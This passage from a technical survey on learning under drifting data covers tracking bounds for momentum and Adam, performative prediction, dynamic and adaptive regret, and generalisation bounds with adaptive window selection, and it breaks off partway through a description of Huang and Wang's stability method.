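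The paper describes the target's path as a random walk, but the reported errors seem to fit a steady drift in one direction better. If the curvature is 1 in every direction, a random walk would give SGD an error of only about 0.055 in the first cell of the table, whereas a steady drift would give about 1.03, the reported value. The formulas for steady drift also fit the other cells to within about 10%. If the target did move steadily, the experiment directly tests the lag formula above, and the results agree with it.

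The penalty also comes from the theorem's limit on the step size, $\gamma\le\mu(1-\beta)^2/(4L^2)$. The effective step is then at most $\mu(1-\beta)/(4L^2)$, which shrinks as $\beta$ approaches 1, and a small effective step means a large lag. For $\mu=L=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, the largest nominal step allowed is 0.0025. All the step sizes in the table exceed this limit, and the paper states that the condition can be conservative. On a quadratic, heavy ball is stable for any step size below $2(1+\beta)/L$, a wider range than for SGD.

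The paper's lower bound relies on a similar restriction. It covers only momentum methods with a constant step size of at most $c_0(1-\beta)^2/L$, where $c_0$ is a constant. In the proof, the targets shift from one block of steps to the next, and after each shift every such method lags for an "inertia window" of order $\kappa/(1-\beta)$ steps. We can recover this length from the restriction alone, which limits the effective step size $\gamma'$ to at most $c_0(1-\beta)/L$. SGD with effective step size $\gamma'$ needs about $1/(\gamma'\mu)$ steps to respond to a change, which is then at least $\kappa/(c_0(1-\beta))$. For $\kappa=1000$ and $\beta=0.9$, the window is of order 10,000 steps. Sahu and colleagues call the penalty an information-theoretic barrier, but it applies to momentum methods with these small steps, and a designer can choose larger ones.

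Momentum can reduce the lag when used with larger steps. An example is the loss $\frac12(\theta_1^2+100\,\theta_2^2)$, with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate and a target that moves by 0.01 per step along the flat direction, $\theta_1$. The steep direction makes SGD unstable at a step size of 0.02, so it cannot closely follow the target along the flat direction, and its best squared error is about 0.27. Polyak's classical tuning for this loss, $\gamma=0.033$ and $\beta=0.67$, gives an error of about 0.11. It reduces the lag from about 0.5 to 0.1, which outweighs the extra noise. Momentum helps here because the loss is poorly conditioned, although the paper lists poor conditioning among the conditions that make momentum worse.

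Momentum slows recovery from a sudden change if $\beta$ is very close to 1. In the long run, heavy ball on a quadratic loss shrinks the error by a factor of $\sqrt\beta$ per step at best, whatever the step size. At an effective step of 0.07 and curvature 1, SGD needs 32 steps to remove nine tenths of a jump, and heavy ball with $\beta=0.9$ needs 28. With $\beta=0.99$, heavy ball overshoots the new target by about half the size of the jump and then oscillates, so the error stays below a tenth of the jump only after about 400 steps. The memory of the momentum, roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, therefore has to be short compared with the time in which the learner should respond. Sahu and colleagues suggest resetting the momentum to zero when recent gradients keep conflicting with it, but they have not proved that this helps.

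### Adam

Adam, the default optimiser for large neural networks, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter. It divides a running average of the gradients, with memory $\beta_1$, by the square root of a running average of their squares, with memory $\beta_2$, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$. In *Adapt or Forget*, Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first tracking bound for Adam. Its drift and start-up terms resemble those for SGD. Averaging the gradients reduces the noise to $(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)$ of its original size but adds an error from outdated gradients. Fluctuations in the step sizes add a second error, which shrinks as $\beta_2$ approaches 1. Raising $\varepsilon$ directly reduces both errors, which fits earlier reports that a larger $\varepsilon$ stabilises Adam when tasks change.

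The bound is too loose to rank SGD and Adam at usual settings. Its term for outdated gradients is $\beta_1^2L^2R^2/(\mu^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $R$ is the diameter of the region that contains the parameters and $\mu$ measures curvature after Adam has rescaled the gradients. The rescaling can multiply curvature by at most $1/\varepsilon$, so $\mu\varepsilon\le L$ and the term is at least $\beta_1^2R^2$. At $\beta_1=0.9$ this is at least $0.81R^2$, while the squared distance between any two points in the region is at most $R^2$. The experiments are more informative and show that, on least squares and three non-convex problems with a target that follows a random walk, SGD did better with high drift and low noise, and Adam did better with low drift and high noise.

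### Targets that respond to the learner

So far the target has moved independently of the learner, but sometimes the learner's own actions move it. For example, applicants adapt to a published classifier, and a lender's decisions change borrowers' later credit scores. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. The data distribution $P(\theta)$ then depends on the parameters $\theta$ in use, so retraining on the latest data changes the distribution again.

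A natural target is a stable point, a $\bar\theta$ that is optimal for the data it produces:

$$\bar\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P(\bar\theta)}[\ell(\theta,z)].$$

A stable point is a set of parameters that retraining leaves unchanged. Exactly one exists if the deployed parameters affect the data weakly enough. Suppose that changing the deployed parameters by one unit changes the expected gradient, through the data alone, by at most $s$. If the loss is $\mu$-strongly convex, the best parameters for the new data move by at most $s/\mu$. When $s<\mu$, retraining from any two starting points brings the parameters closer together each round, and both runs converge to the same stable point.

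For example, suppose a lender predicts a group's default rate $y$ by a number $\theta$, and a higher prediction raises interest rates and so causes more defaults: $y=0.1+0.5\,\theta+\text{noise}$. With the loss $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$, we have $\mu=1$ and $s=0.5$. Repeated retraining converges to $\bar\theta=0.2$, where the lender predicts 20% defaults and 20% occur. If the coefficient 0.5 were 1.2 instead, each retraining would move the prediction further from the value at which it equals the outcome.

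When the environment changes as well, the stable point moves. Cutler and colleagues show that SGD can track it even though the learner samples from the data that its current parameters produce rather than the data at the stable point. The resulting error in the gradient is at most proportional to the distance from the stable point, so it weakens the pull towards that point without reversing it. Their guarantees for drift over time carry over with essentially no loss in efficiency. The feedback can still increase the lag considerably. If the base rate of 0.1 in the lending example rises steadily, the stable point moves twice as fast as it would without feedback and the pull towards it is half as strong, so the lag is four times as large.

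A stable point may not have the lowest loss, because the gradient leaves out the learner's influence on the data. Suppose that defaults are themselves costly, so that the loss is $\frac12(\theta-y)^2+0.1\,y$. The added term does not contain $\theta$ explicitly, so the gradient and the stable point stay the same, and the loss there is 0.020 apart from noise. If the lender predicted 0, only 10% of the group would default and the loss would fall to 0.015, although the prediction would be wrong. Cutler and colleagues track stable points because finding the true minimiser is typically much harder. A small tracking error therefore means that the learner is close to a point where its predictions fit the data they help to create, even if other parameters would give a lower loss.

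## Dynamic regret: comparing the learner with a changing best answer

Tracking error measures the distance between parameters, but when a loss is nearly flat, parameters that are far apart can perform almost equally well. Regret measures the excess loss directly. If the curvature lies between $\mu$ and $L$ and the minimiser lies inside the allowed region, the excess loss at each step is between $\mu/2$ and $L/2$ times the squared distance to the minimiser. The squared distance then determines the excess loss to within a factor of $\kappa = L/\mu$. Regret is also meaningful without strong convexity.

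The theory of regret comes from online convex optimisation, which makes no statistical assumptions about the sequence of losses. At each step the learner chooses $\theta_t$ from a convex region of diameter $R$ and then incurs the loss $F_t(\theta_t)$. The losses can be any convex functions whose gradients have norm at most $G$.

### Static, dynamic and adaptive regret

Static regret compares the learner with the best single answer in hindsight:

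$$\sum_{t=1}^T F_t(\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^T F_t(\theta).$$

Dynamic regret, which goes back to Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, compares it with a sequence of answers $u_1,\dots,u_T$, called comparators:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T F_t(\theta_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T F_t(u_t).$$

If all the comparators are the same, this is regret against a fixed answer. The strictest choice is $u_t=\theta^*_t$, the minimiser at each step.

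Static and dynamic regret can differ enormously. Let the loss be $\frac12(\theta-c_t)^2$, with the centre $c_t$ alternating between $+1$ and $-1$. The best single answer is 0. A learner that stays there has no static regret, but it is one unit from the minimiser at every step and loses $\frac12$ each time. SGD with step size $1/t$ does nearly the same, and after a million steps its static regret is about 8 and its dynamic regret about 500,000. A learner that jumps to each new centre does worse, because it is always two units from the next one and loses 2 per step.

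Adaptive regret lies between these measures. It is the largest static regret over any interval of a given length, so the learner has to compete with the best fixed answer for each such interval. The table compares two learners over a million steps and, for adaptive regret, uses the worst interval of any length. The second row adapts an example from *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013).

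| Losses | Learner | Static | Adaptive | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\frac12(\theta-c_t)^2$, centre alternates between $\pm1$ | stays at 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| $\theta^2$, then $(\theta-1)^2$ from halfway | stays at 0.5 | 0 | 125,000 | 250,000 |

Adaptive regret is large when the learner fails to respond to a single lasting change, but it stays small under the alternation because no fixed answer does much better than 0 on any interval. Zhao, Xie and colleagues note in *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) that the relationship between adaptive and dynamic regret is, in general, unclear for convex losses. A single algorithm can still control both, as Zhang, Lu and Yang showed in *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) by bounding dynamic regret over every interval.

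The strictest comparators, the minimisers of each $F_t$, are unsuitable if $F_t$ is the loss on a single noisy example. For fair coin flips and the loss $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$, the minimiser for each flip is the flip's own outcome, which has zero loss. The correct answer, 0.5, has a loss of $\frac18$ on every flip, so a learner that always gives it has dynamic regret $T/8$ after $T$ flips. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) point out in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* that minimising regret against such comparators leads to overfitting. We can avoid this by using the expected loss for $F_t$, as Besbes and colleagues do, or by allowing only comparators that move slowly. Some critics of the tracking view object that continual learning has no natural comparator.

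### Path length and variation budget

No learner can have low dynamic regret on every sequence, so the bounds depend on how much the problem changes. The path length measures the movement of the comparators:

$$P_T=\sum_{t=2}^T\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert .$$

The variation budget $V_T$ is an upper limit on the total change in the losses, taking the largest change anywhere in the region at each step:

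$$\sum_{t=2}^T\ \sup_\theta\,|F_t(\theta)-F_{t-1}(\theta)|\ \le\ V_T .$$

The path length and the total variation $V_T$ can each be small when the other is large. Suppose the loss on the interval from $-1$ to $1$ alternates between $a\theta$ and $-a\theta$, with $a=0.0000005$. The minimiser jumps from one end to the other at every step, so its path length over a million steps is about two million. But the losses are almost flat, so their total variation is only about 1. The opposite happens when the earlier regression alternates between inputs $\pm1$ and $\pm3$. The best answer stays at 2, so the path length is zero, but for $\theta$ between 1 and 3 the loss changes by up to 4 at every step, so $V_T$ is about four million over a million steps.

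### How gradient descent follows a comparator

The bound for path length follows from the algebra of the SGD recursion. Take a gradient step of size $\gamma$, and return the parameters to the nearest allowed point if they leave the region. With $g_t$ for the gradient, the distance to the comparator satisfies

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-u_t\rVert^2\le\lVert\theta_t-u_t\rVert^2-2\gamma\langle g_t,\theta_t-u_t\rangle+\gamma^2G^2 .$$

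Convexity makes the excess loss $F_t(\theta_t)-F_t(u_t)$ at most $\langle g_t,\theta_t-u_t\rangle$. If the comparator stays put, the squared distances cancel when we add up the steps. If it moves by $s$, the squared distance rises by at most $2Rs$. The total is therefore

$$\text{dynamic regret}\ \le\ \frac{R^2+2RP_T}{2\gamma}+\frac{\gamma G^2T}{2}.$$

A step size $\gamma$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the usual choice for a fixed target, gives Zinkevich's rate of $\sqrt T\,(1+P_T)$. Knowing $P_T$ allows larger steps, which improve the rate to $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. With $R=G=1$, a million steps and a path length of 100, the bound on average regret falls from 0.10 at $\gamma=0.001$ to 0.014 at $\gamma=0.014$. Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve worst-case regret of lower order than $G\sqrt{T(R^2+RP_T)}$.

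Easier losses allow better rates. If the losses are strongly convex and smooth and the gradients are exact, each step removes a fixed fraction of the error, and regret against the minimisers is of order $P_T$, without the factor $\sqrt T$. For losses that are smooth but not strongly convex, *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret* (2026) quotes a bound in which the total change in the gradients replaces $T$, which makes the bound much smaller if the losses barely change.

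### Restarts and the variation budget

Besbes and colleagues reduced the changing problem to a series of nearly stationary ones. Their learner receives unbiased but noisy gradients, runs an ordinary algorithm for $b$ steps, and then starts afresh. Its regret has two parts:

1. **Learning within a batch.** Against the best fixed answer for a batch, gradient descent has regret of order $\sqrt b$. There are $T/b$ batches, which makes $T/\sqrt b$ in total.
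2. **Change within a batch.** Suppose the losses change by $V_j$ in total during batch $j$. The answer that was best at the start can get worse by at most $V_j$, and any rival can improve by at most $V_j$. The old answer is therefore never more than $2V_j$ worse than the current best, which costs at most $2bV_j$ over the batch and $2bV_T$ over all batches.

Balancing $T/\sqrt b$ against $bV_T$ gives batches of about $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$ steps and regret of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For $T=1{,}000{,}000$ and $V_T=1{,}000$, the batches have about 100 steps and the average regret is of order 0.1. The next table keeps the factor of 2 and sets the constant in the learning term to 1:

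| Batch length | Learning cost per step | Cost of change per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.158 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

Restarts simplify the proof, but Besbes and colleagues show that gradient descent using a constant step size proportional to $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$ achieves the same rate without them.

Their lower bound shows that noise makes this rate unavoidable. Suppose a coin flip at the start of each batch chooses between two nearly flat losses whose slopes differ by about $\delta$. With noise of variance 1, a learner needs about $1/\delta^2$ gradients to tell which loss was chosen. If the batch ends after that many steps, the learner has been guessing for most of it, and its regret is about $\delta$ per step. The losses change by about $\delta$ every $1/\delta^2$ steps, so $V_T/T$ is about $\delta^3$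 and the regret per step is of order $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$. In the example, $\delta$ is about 0.1 and a new loss arrives every 100 steps, which matches the upper bound. The lower bound for momentum with small steps uses similar batches.

For strongly convex losses, regret against the best fixed answer grows only as $\log b$ within a batch of $b$ steps. Batches of about $\sqrt{T/V_T}$ steps then give regret of order $\sqrt{V_TT}$, up to a logarithmic factor, which a modified procedure removes. Here the bound depends on changes in the loss only on the region spanned by the minimisers. With the same $T$ and $V_T$ as before, the batches have about 32 steps and the average regret is of order 0.03.

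| Losses, with noisy gradients | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | $\sqrt T$ | $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Strongly convex | $\log T$ | $\sqrt{V_TT}$ |

The strongly convex rate agrees with the tracking floor, $\Delta^{2/3}$. In the hardest sequences, the minimiser jumps by about $\delta$ every $1/\delta^2$ steps, and the excess loss is of order $\delta^2$. On average, the minimiser moves $\Delta\approx\delta^3$ per step and the loss near the minimisers changes by $V_T/T\approx\delta^4$ per step. The excess loss is therefore of order $\Delta^{2/3}$, which here equals $\sqrt{V_T/T}$ up to a constant. The variation bound is looser for a target that moves gradually back and forth across a wide region, because $V_T$ includes changes in the loss far from the current minimiser.

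### A constant rate of change leaves a steady error

If the losses change by $v$ per step on average, then $V_T=vT$ and the bound on average regret is of order $v^{1/3}$ for convex losses and $v^{1/2}$ for strongly convex ones. Neither bound depends on $T$, so a longer run does not improve the guarantee. Besbes and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm, worst-case regret grows in proportion to $T$ if $V_T$ does.

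A simple case shows why, even without noise. Suppose a fair coin flip at each step decides whether the loss is $a\theta$ or $-a\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The learner's expected loss is zero whatever it does, while the best answer has loss $-a$, so the expected regret grows by $a$ at every step.

The learner therefore converges, in the sense that its average regret goes to zero, only if changes become rarer or smaller over time. A stream with a fixed number of task changes meets this condition, but one with a substantial change every thousand steps does not. The steady error in the second stream may still be small. If each change has size 1, the general bound gives an average regret of order 0.1, and a learner that knows the task boundaries can restart at them and reduce this to about $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03$.

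Even a little change in the losses also raises regret substantially. For convex losses and a million steps, the average regret is of order 0.001 if the losses are fixed and 0.01 if their total variation over the whole run, $V_T$, is 1. It stays of order 0.001 only if $V_T$ is at most about 0.001.

Even a learner that knows the target exactly may be unable to follow it if its total movement is limited. Patel (2026), in *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, sets this limit to $S$. If the target alternates between the ends of the region in long blocks and $S$ is less than a small constant times $P_T$, regret grows in proportion to $T$. In one simulation with $P_T=\sqrt T$, as $T$ increased from 250 to 8,000, the average regret of an unrestricted learner fell from 0.060 to 0.011 of the maximum $GR$, while that of a learner with $S=P_T/4$ stayed near 0.5. Penalties that keep a continual learner close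 to its old parameters could have a similar effect, although they discourage movement rather than cap it.

Path length alone doesn't determine dynamic regret. A random walk with steps of 0.001 covers a path of 1,000 in a million steps but typically ends about one unit from its start. A learner that barely moves may therefore do well against it.

### When the amount of change is unknown

The best batch length and step size depend on $V_T$ or $P_T$, which a learner rarely knows in advance. In the restart example, suppose the true variation is 10,000 instead of 1,000. With batches of 100 steps, the regret due to change rises from 0.2 to 2 per step, whereas batches of nine steps would have kept the total regret near 0.5 per step. Besbes and colleagues left open how to adapt to an unknown $V_T$.

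The usual solution is a weighted combination of learners, as in Khodadadian's method, with weights that shrink exponentially with each learner's past loss. Ader, by Zhang and colleagues, runs copies of gradient descent, each with double the step size of the one before. Eleven copies are enough for a million steps, and the combination achieves the optimal $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ regret without knowing $P_T$. An improved version computes only one gradient per step, at the averaged parameters $\theta_t$, and scores a copy with parameters $\theta$ by $\langle g_t,\theta-\theta_t\rangle$. Because the losses are convex, these scores are enough to bound the regret, so this version avoids the extra observations that Khodadadian's method needs. Zhao and colleagues reduced the projections onto the allowed region at each step from one per copy to one in total.

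*Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Aggarwal, 2026) combines learners that restart every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on. A million steps require 21 learners. The method does not require the path length or the size of the gradients and noise as inputs. When the noise has finite variance, regret is of the optimal order $(G+\sigma)\sqrt{T(R^2+RP_T)}$. The method also works when rare, very large errors make the variance infinite, though regret then grows faster with $T$.

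Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity*, apply the same idea to a seller who posts one price per period and observes only the revenue. They estimate gradients by slightly perturbing the price, and weight several restart schedules by how well each performs. They also list alternatives, including detecting changes statistically and giving old data less weight.

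Adaptation does not remove the steady error. A variation budget can also be hard to interpret when the losses respond to the learner. *Online Learning with Continuous Variations* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that learns to imitate an expert. The system's current policy determines which situations it encounters, and therefore its next loss. The variation is zero if the policy never changes and can grow in proportion to $T$ if the policy keeps changing drastically, so nobody can fix a budget beforehand.

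Cheng and colleagues instead assume that the gradient of the loss changes continuously with the learner's decision. They prove that driving average dynamic regret to zero is then equivalent to finding a stable point, as in performative prediction. Finding one can be computationally very hard, but it becomes tractable under additional conditions on how the losses change with the decision.

### Local regret for non-convex losses

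For a neural network, even a fixed loss may have a global minimum that no practical algorithm can find, so regret against $\theta^*_t$ is not a realistic standard. Local regret replaces excess loss with a measure of how far the gradient is from zero, its value at a stationary point. Earlier versions used the gradient of the average loss over a sliding window.

*A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Hallak, 2026) shows that such averaging can hide a learner's failure to track the changing optimum. Let the loss alternate between $M\theta$ and $-M\theta$ on the interval from $-1$ to $1$. Over any window of even length, the average loss is zero for every $\theta$, so a learner that stays at 0 looks perfect, although its dynamic regret is $MT$. Hallak concludes that windowed regret is an unsound benchmark. This conclusion holds if the alternation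 is a real change in the objective, but if it is only sampling noise, averaging it out is correct, as with the coin flips.

Hallak's framework uses the current loss instead. It covers composite objectives $f_t(\theta)+h(\theta)$, where $f_t$ is smooth but possibly non-convex and changes over time. The convex part $h$ is fixed and can contain a penalty or limits on the parameters. A proximal-gradient step moves against the gradient of $f_t$ and then corrects for $h$:

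$$\theta_t^+=\arg\min_z\Big\{\gamma h(z)+\tfrac12\big\lVert z-(\theta_t-\gamma\nabla f_t(\theta_t))\big\rVert^2\Big\},\qquad r_t=\frac{\lVert\theta_t-\theta_t^+\rVert}{\gamma}.$$

Local regret is the sum of the residuals $r_t$. Without $h$, the residual is simply the length of the gradient.

Low local regret is also impossible if the losses can change without limit, so the bounds depend on the total change in the gradients, $W_T=\sum_t\sup_\theta\lVert\nabla f_{t+1}(\theta)-\nabla f_t(\theta)\rVert$. Hallak analyses two algorithms. The first repeats the proximal step on each loss until the residual is at most $\epsilon$. When the next loss arrives, the residual exceeds $\epsilon$ by at most the change in the gradient, so local regret is at most about $R/\gamma+\epsilon T+W_T$. The second takes one step per loss and has local regret of order $\sqrt{T(1+W_T)}$.

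Suppose the gradients change by 0.001 per step and $R$, the smoothness constant and the bound on the losses are all 1. With $\gamma=0.5$, the bound on the average residual is about 0.09 for the single-step method. Repeated steps with $\epsilon=0.001$ reduce it to 0.002, but the worst-case bound is 16 million steps per loss. As with convex losses, both residuals level off above zero. The theorems require exact gradients, so they do not cover SGD.

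The guarantee from a small residual depends on the shape of the loss. For convex losses, the excess loss is at most a constant times the residual, so vanishing average local regret implies vanishing average dynamic regret. The parameters can still be far from the minimiser. For example, on a parabola with curvature 0.01, a point ten units from the minimiser has a gradient of only 0.1.

Without convexity, the loss can stay high as well. For example, $F_t(\theta)=(\theta^2-1)^2+a_t\theta$ has two valleys, near $-1$ and $+1$. At $a_t=-0.3$ the right valley is deeper, and a learner at its bottom has the best answer. If $a_t$ slowly rises to $0.3$, the left valley becomes deeper by about 0.6. The learner can stay at the bottom of the right valley throughout, with a gradient near zero and almost no local regret, but its loss is then about 0.6 higher than that of the best answer at every step from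 then on. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition excludes such cases because it requires the gradient to be large wherever the excess loss is large.

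## Generalisation bounds when the distribution drifts

Dynamic regret adds up losses over a whole run, whereas a generalisation bound for drifting data limits how much worse a predictor learned from the examples so far can be, at a given time, than the best one in its class under the current distribution. The standard approach is to train only on recent examples, and the hard part is deciding how many to use.

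### Training on a recent window

Suppose the examples are independent, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the hypothesis $\hat h$ with the lowest average loss on the last $r$ examples. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the hypothesis class.

Hoeffding's inequality requires independence but not identical distributions. With high probability, the average loss of every hypothesis on the window is therefore within order $\sqrt{d/r}$ of its own mean, which is the average of its expected losses over the last $r$ steps. This mean may differ from the current expected loss. If no hypothesis's expected loss changes by more than $D$ per step, the oldest example in the window is out of date by at most $rD$ and the average example by about half that. The chain of inequalities from the PAC proof then gives

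$$F_t(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}F_t(h)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac dr}+rD,$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants. The sampling term falls as the window grows and the drift term rises. For $d=10$ and $D=0.0001$:

| Window $r$ | Sampling term | Drift term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.03 |

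Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best window and its error:

$$r^\star=\Big(\frac{\sqrt d}{2D}\Big)^{2/3}\approx630,\qquad \text{error}\approx1.9\,(dD)^{1/3}\approx0.19 .$$

Halving the error requires drift that is eight times slower. The exponents match those for restarted gradient descent on convex losses, because restarting also discards old data.

The bound is a good guide to how the error scales, but its constants make it a poor estimate of the error's size. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) gives a version with explicit constants. When this version is combined with a textbook estimate of the sampling term, the smallest excess error it guarantees with 95% confidence in this example is about 0.76, at a window of about 2,300.

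### When some hypothesis is always correct

The theory began with an easier problem, in which the input distribution stays fixed and only the correct labelling function changes. Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, let this function move slowly within the hypothesis class, so at every moment some hypothesis has zero error. They measured drift as the probability that two consecutive labelling functions disagree on a random input.

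*Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (1994) analyses a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the most recent examples. The learner achieves error $\varepsilon$ if the drift per step is at most of order $\varepsilon^2/(d\ln\frac1\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. For half-spaces and axis-aligned boxes, no algorithm can tolerate drift above order $\varepsilon^2/d$, even with unlimited computation.

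Bartlett (1992, *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*) studied changes in the input distribution and in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The second case is harder because it allows noisy labels and imperfect hypotheses. For this case, Barve and Long (1996, *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*) proved that a learner can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best hypothesis if the drift is at most of order $\varepsilon^3/(d\log\frac1\varepsilon)$, but not if it is above order $\varepsilon^3/d$. Long later removed the logarithm, which gives the error of order $(dD)^{1/3}$ derived above.

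The difference between $\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon^3$ comes from how quickly data expose a bad hypothesis. If the correct hypothesis makes no mistakes, one that is wrong on 5% of inputs will almost certainly give itself away within 100 examples. If the best hypothesis is wrong 30% of the time, distinguishing it from one that is wrong 35% of the time takes several hundred. The sampling term is therefore of order $d/r$ in the easier case, instead of $\sqrt{d/r}$. Without constants and logarithms, the same example gives:

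| | Some hypothesis is always correct | No hypothesis is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling term | $d/r$ | $\sqrt{d/r}$ |
| Best window | 316 | 630 |
| Error | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| Order of the error | $(dD)^{1/2}$ | $(dD)^{1/3}$ |

The powers 1/2 and 1/3 also appeared in the average dynamic regret for strongly convex and merely convex losses.

Even when the correct function is fixed and the labels contain no noise, drift in the inputs can cause errors, because a hypothesis may fit all the old inputs and fail on new ones. Barve and Long show that any algorithm that fits its examples perfectly achieves error $\varepsilon$ in this case if the inputs drift by at most order $\varepsilon^2/(d\log\frac1\varepsilon)$ per step.

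### Measuring the drift

Early papers that let the whole distribution drift measured $D$ by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. But the derivation of the windowed bound used only changes in the expected loss of hypotheses in the class. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore measure drift by the discrepancy

$$\operatorname{disc}(P,Q)=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|F_P(h)-F_Q(h)\big| ,$$

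where $F_P(h)$ is the expected loss of $h$ under $P$. For losses between 0 and 1, the discrepancy is never larger than the total variation, and it can be much smaller.

They illustrate this with two tall rectangles. Under $P$, points are spread evenly over a rectangle with horizontal coordinate from $-1$ to $1$ and vertical coordinate from $-1$ to $99$. Under $Q$, the vertical coordinate runs from $-99$ to $1$. The rectangles share 2% of their area, so the total variation is 0.98. If the label and every hypothesis depend only on whether the horizontal coordinate exceeds some threshold, each hypothesis has the same loss under $P$ and $Q$, because that coordinate has the same distribution under both. The discrepancy is therefore zero. A bound based on total variation treats $P$ and $Q$ as almost unrelated, although a learner can pool their data as if they came from one distribution.

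Discrepancy can still exaggerate the harm from drift, because it reflects any change in the losses, even one that leaves the ranking of the hypotheses intact. In the earlier regression, wider inputs raised the excess loss ninefold, which is a large discrepancy, but the old data remained valid because the best slope did not change.

Peng and colleagues similarly criticise bounds for continual learning that grow linearly with the distance between task distributions, because this distance can be large even when the tasks are closely related. If one task has Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and another has the same inputs multiplied by $s$, the distance is proportional to $|s^2-1|$, so for $s=10$ it is 99 times the constant of proportionality. Their own bounds, which rely on a true predictor shared by all tasks, grow only with the logarithm of $s$.

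### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window requires $D$, which a learner rarely knows and usually cannot estimate directly, because it sees only one example from each distribution. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) shows how to adapt to an unknown drift rate when some hypothesis is always correct. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) solves the general problem for independent examples.

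Their algorithm never estimates the drift. It checks whether a longer window would help:

1. Start with a window of $r=1$.
2. For every hypothesis, compare the average loss on the last $r$ examples with the average on the last $2r$, and find the largest difference.
3. If this difference is at most $4S(r)$, double $r$ and repeat. Here $S(r)$ is a bound on the sampling error, of order $\sqrt{d/r}$ apart from a very slowly growing term.
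4. Otherwise, or when there are no more data, stop and train on the last $r$ examples.

Doubling the window reduces the sampling error by a known amount. It increases the drift error by at most the discrepancy between the average distributions of the two windows, which the learner can estimate because each average is taken over at least $r$ examples. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, some distribution in the last $2r$ steps must differ from the current one by more than $S(r)$, so the error bound for any window of $2r$ or more examples also exceeds $S(r)$.

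With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting excess error is of order

$$\min_r\Big[\sqrt{\frac dr}+\max_{s<r}\operatorname{disc}(P_t,P_{t-s})+\sqrt{\frac{\log(\log(r+1)/\delta)}{r}}\Big].$$

This is the error of the best window up to a constant factor, at most 21 in the proof. Without drift, the window grows to cover nearly all the data, or at least half, and the bound is close to the i.i.d. one. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and the small logarithmic term.

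We apply the algorithm to the running example, assuming that the discrepancy from the current distribution grows by 0.0001 with each step into the past. We take $S(r)=\sqrt{10/r}$ and ignore sampling fluctuations.

| Window $r$ | Difference between $r$ and $2r$ | Threshold $4S(r)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.40 | double |
| 2,048 | 0.10 | 0.28 | double |
| 4,096 | 0.205 | 0.198 | stop |

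The chosen window is more than six times the ideal size of 630, and the bound at that window is 0.46 instead of 0.19. The difference in step 2 cannot exceed ½, because the two windows share half their examples. The threshold is above ½ for all windows up to 512, so the algorithm always uses at least 1,024 examples if it has them, even if the distribution changed completely 100 steps ago. These high thresholds keep the error within the guaranteed factor but make the algorithm slow to respond to drift.

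The adaptive bound is an important improvement over earlier bounds because its drift term contains the largest distance from the current distribution instead of the sum of all the steps in between. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a stream in which the labels on two tiny intervals keep flipping. The distribution changes by $D$ at every step, but no past distribution is more than $D$ from the current one. For $D=0.001$ and a million examples, the older bound is of order $D^{1/3}=0.1$, while the adaptive bound is about 0.002, ignoring constants, because the learner can safely use the whole history.

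Finding the largest difference in step 2 can be hard. For binary classification, the learner can flip the labels of the more recent half of the $2r$ examples and train a classifier on both halves together. If the best classifier fits this mixture well, the two halves follow different rules. This works for any class that contains the opposite of each of its hypotheses, but it requires finding the classifier with the lowest training error, which is intractable for many classes. If the learner can only approximate the difference to within a factor $\alpha$, the guarantee gets worse by a factor of order $\alpha^2$.

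### Comparing solutions instead of distributions

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare the trained models themselves. In their setting, each time period brings a batch of $B$ examples, and $d$ is the number of parameters. At period $n$, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Take windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on periods, up to the longest one available.
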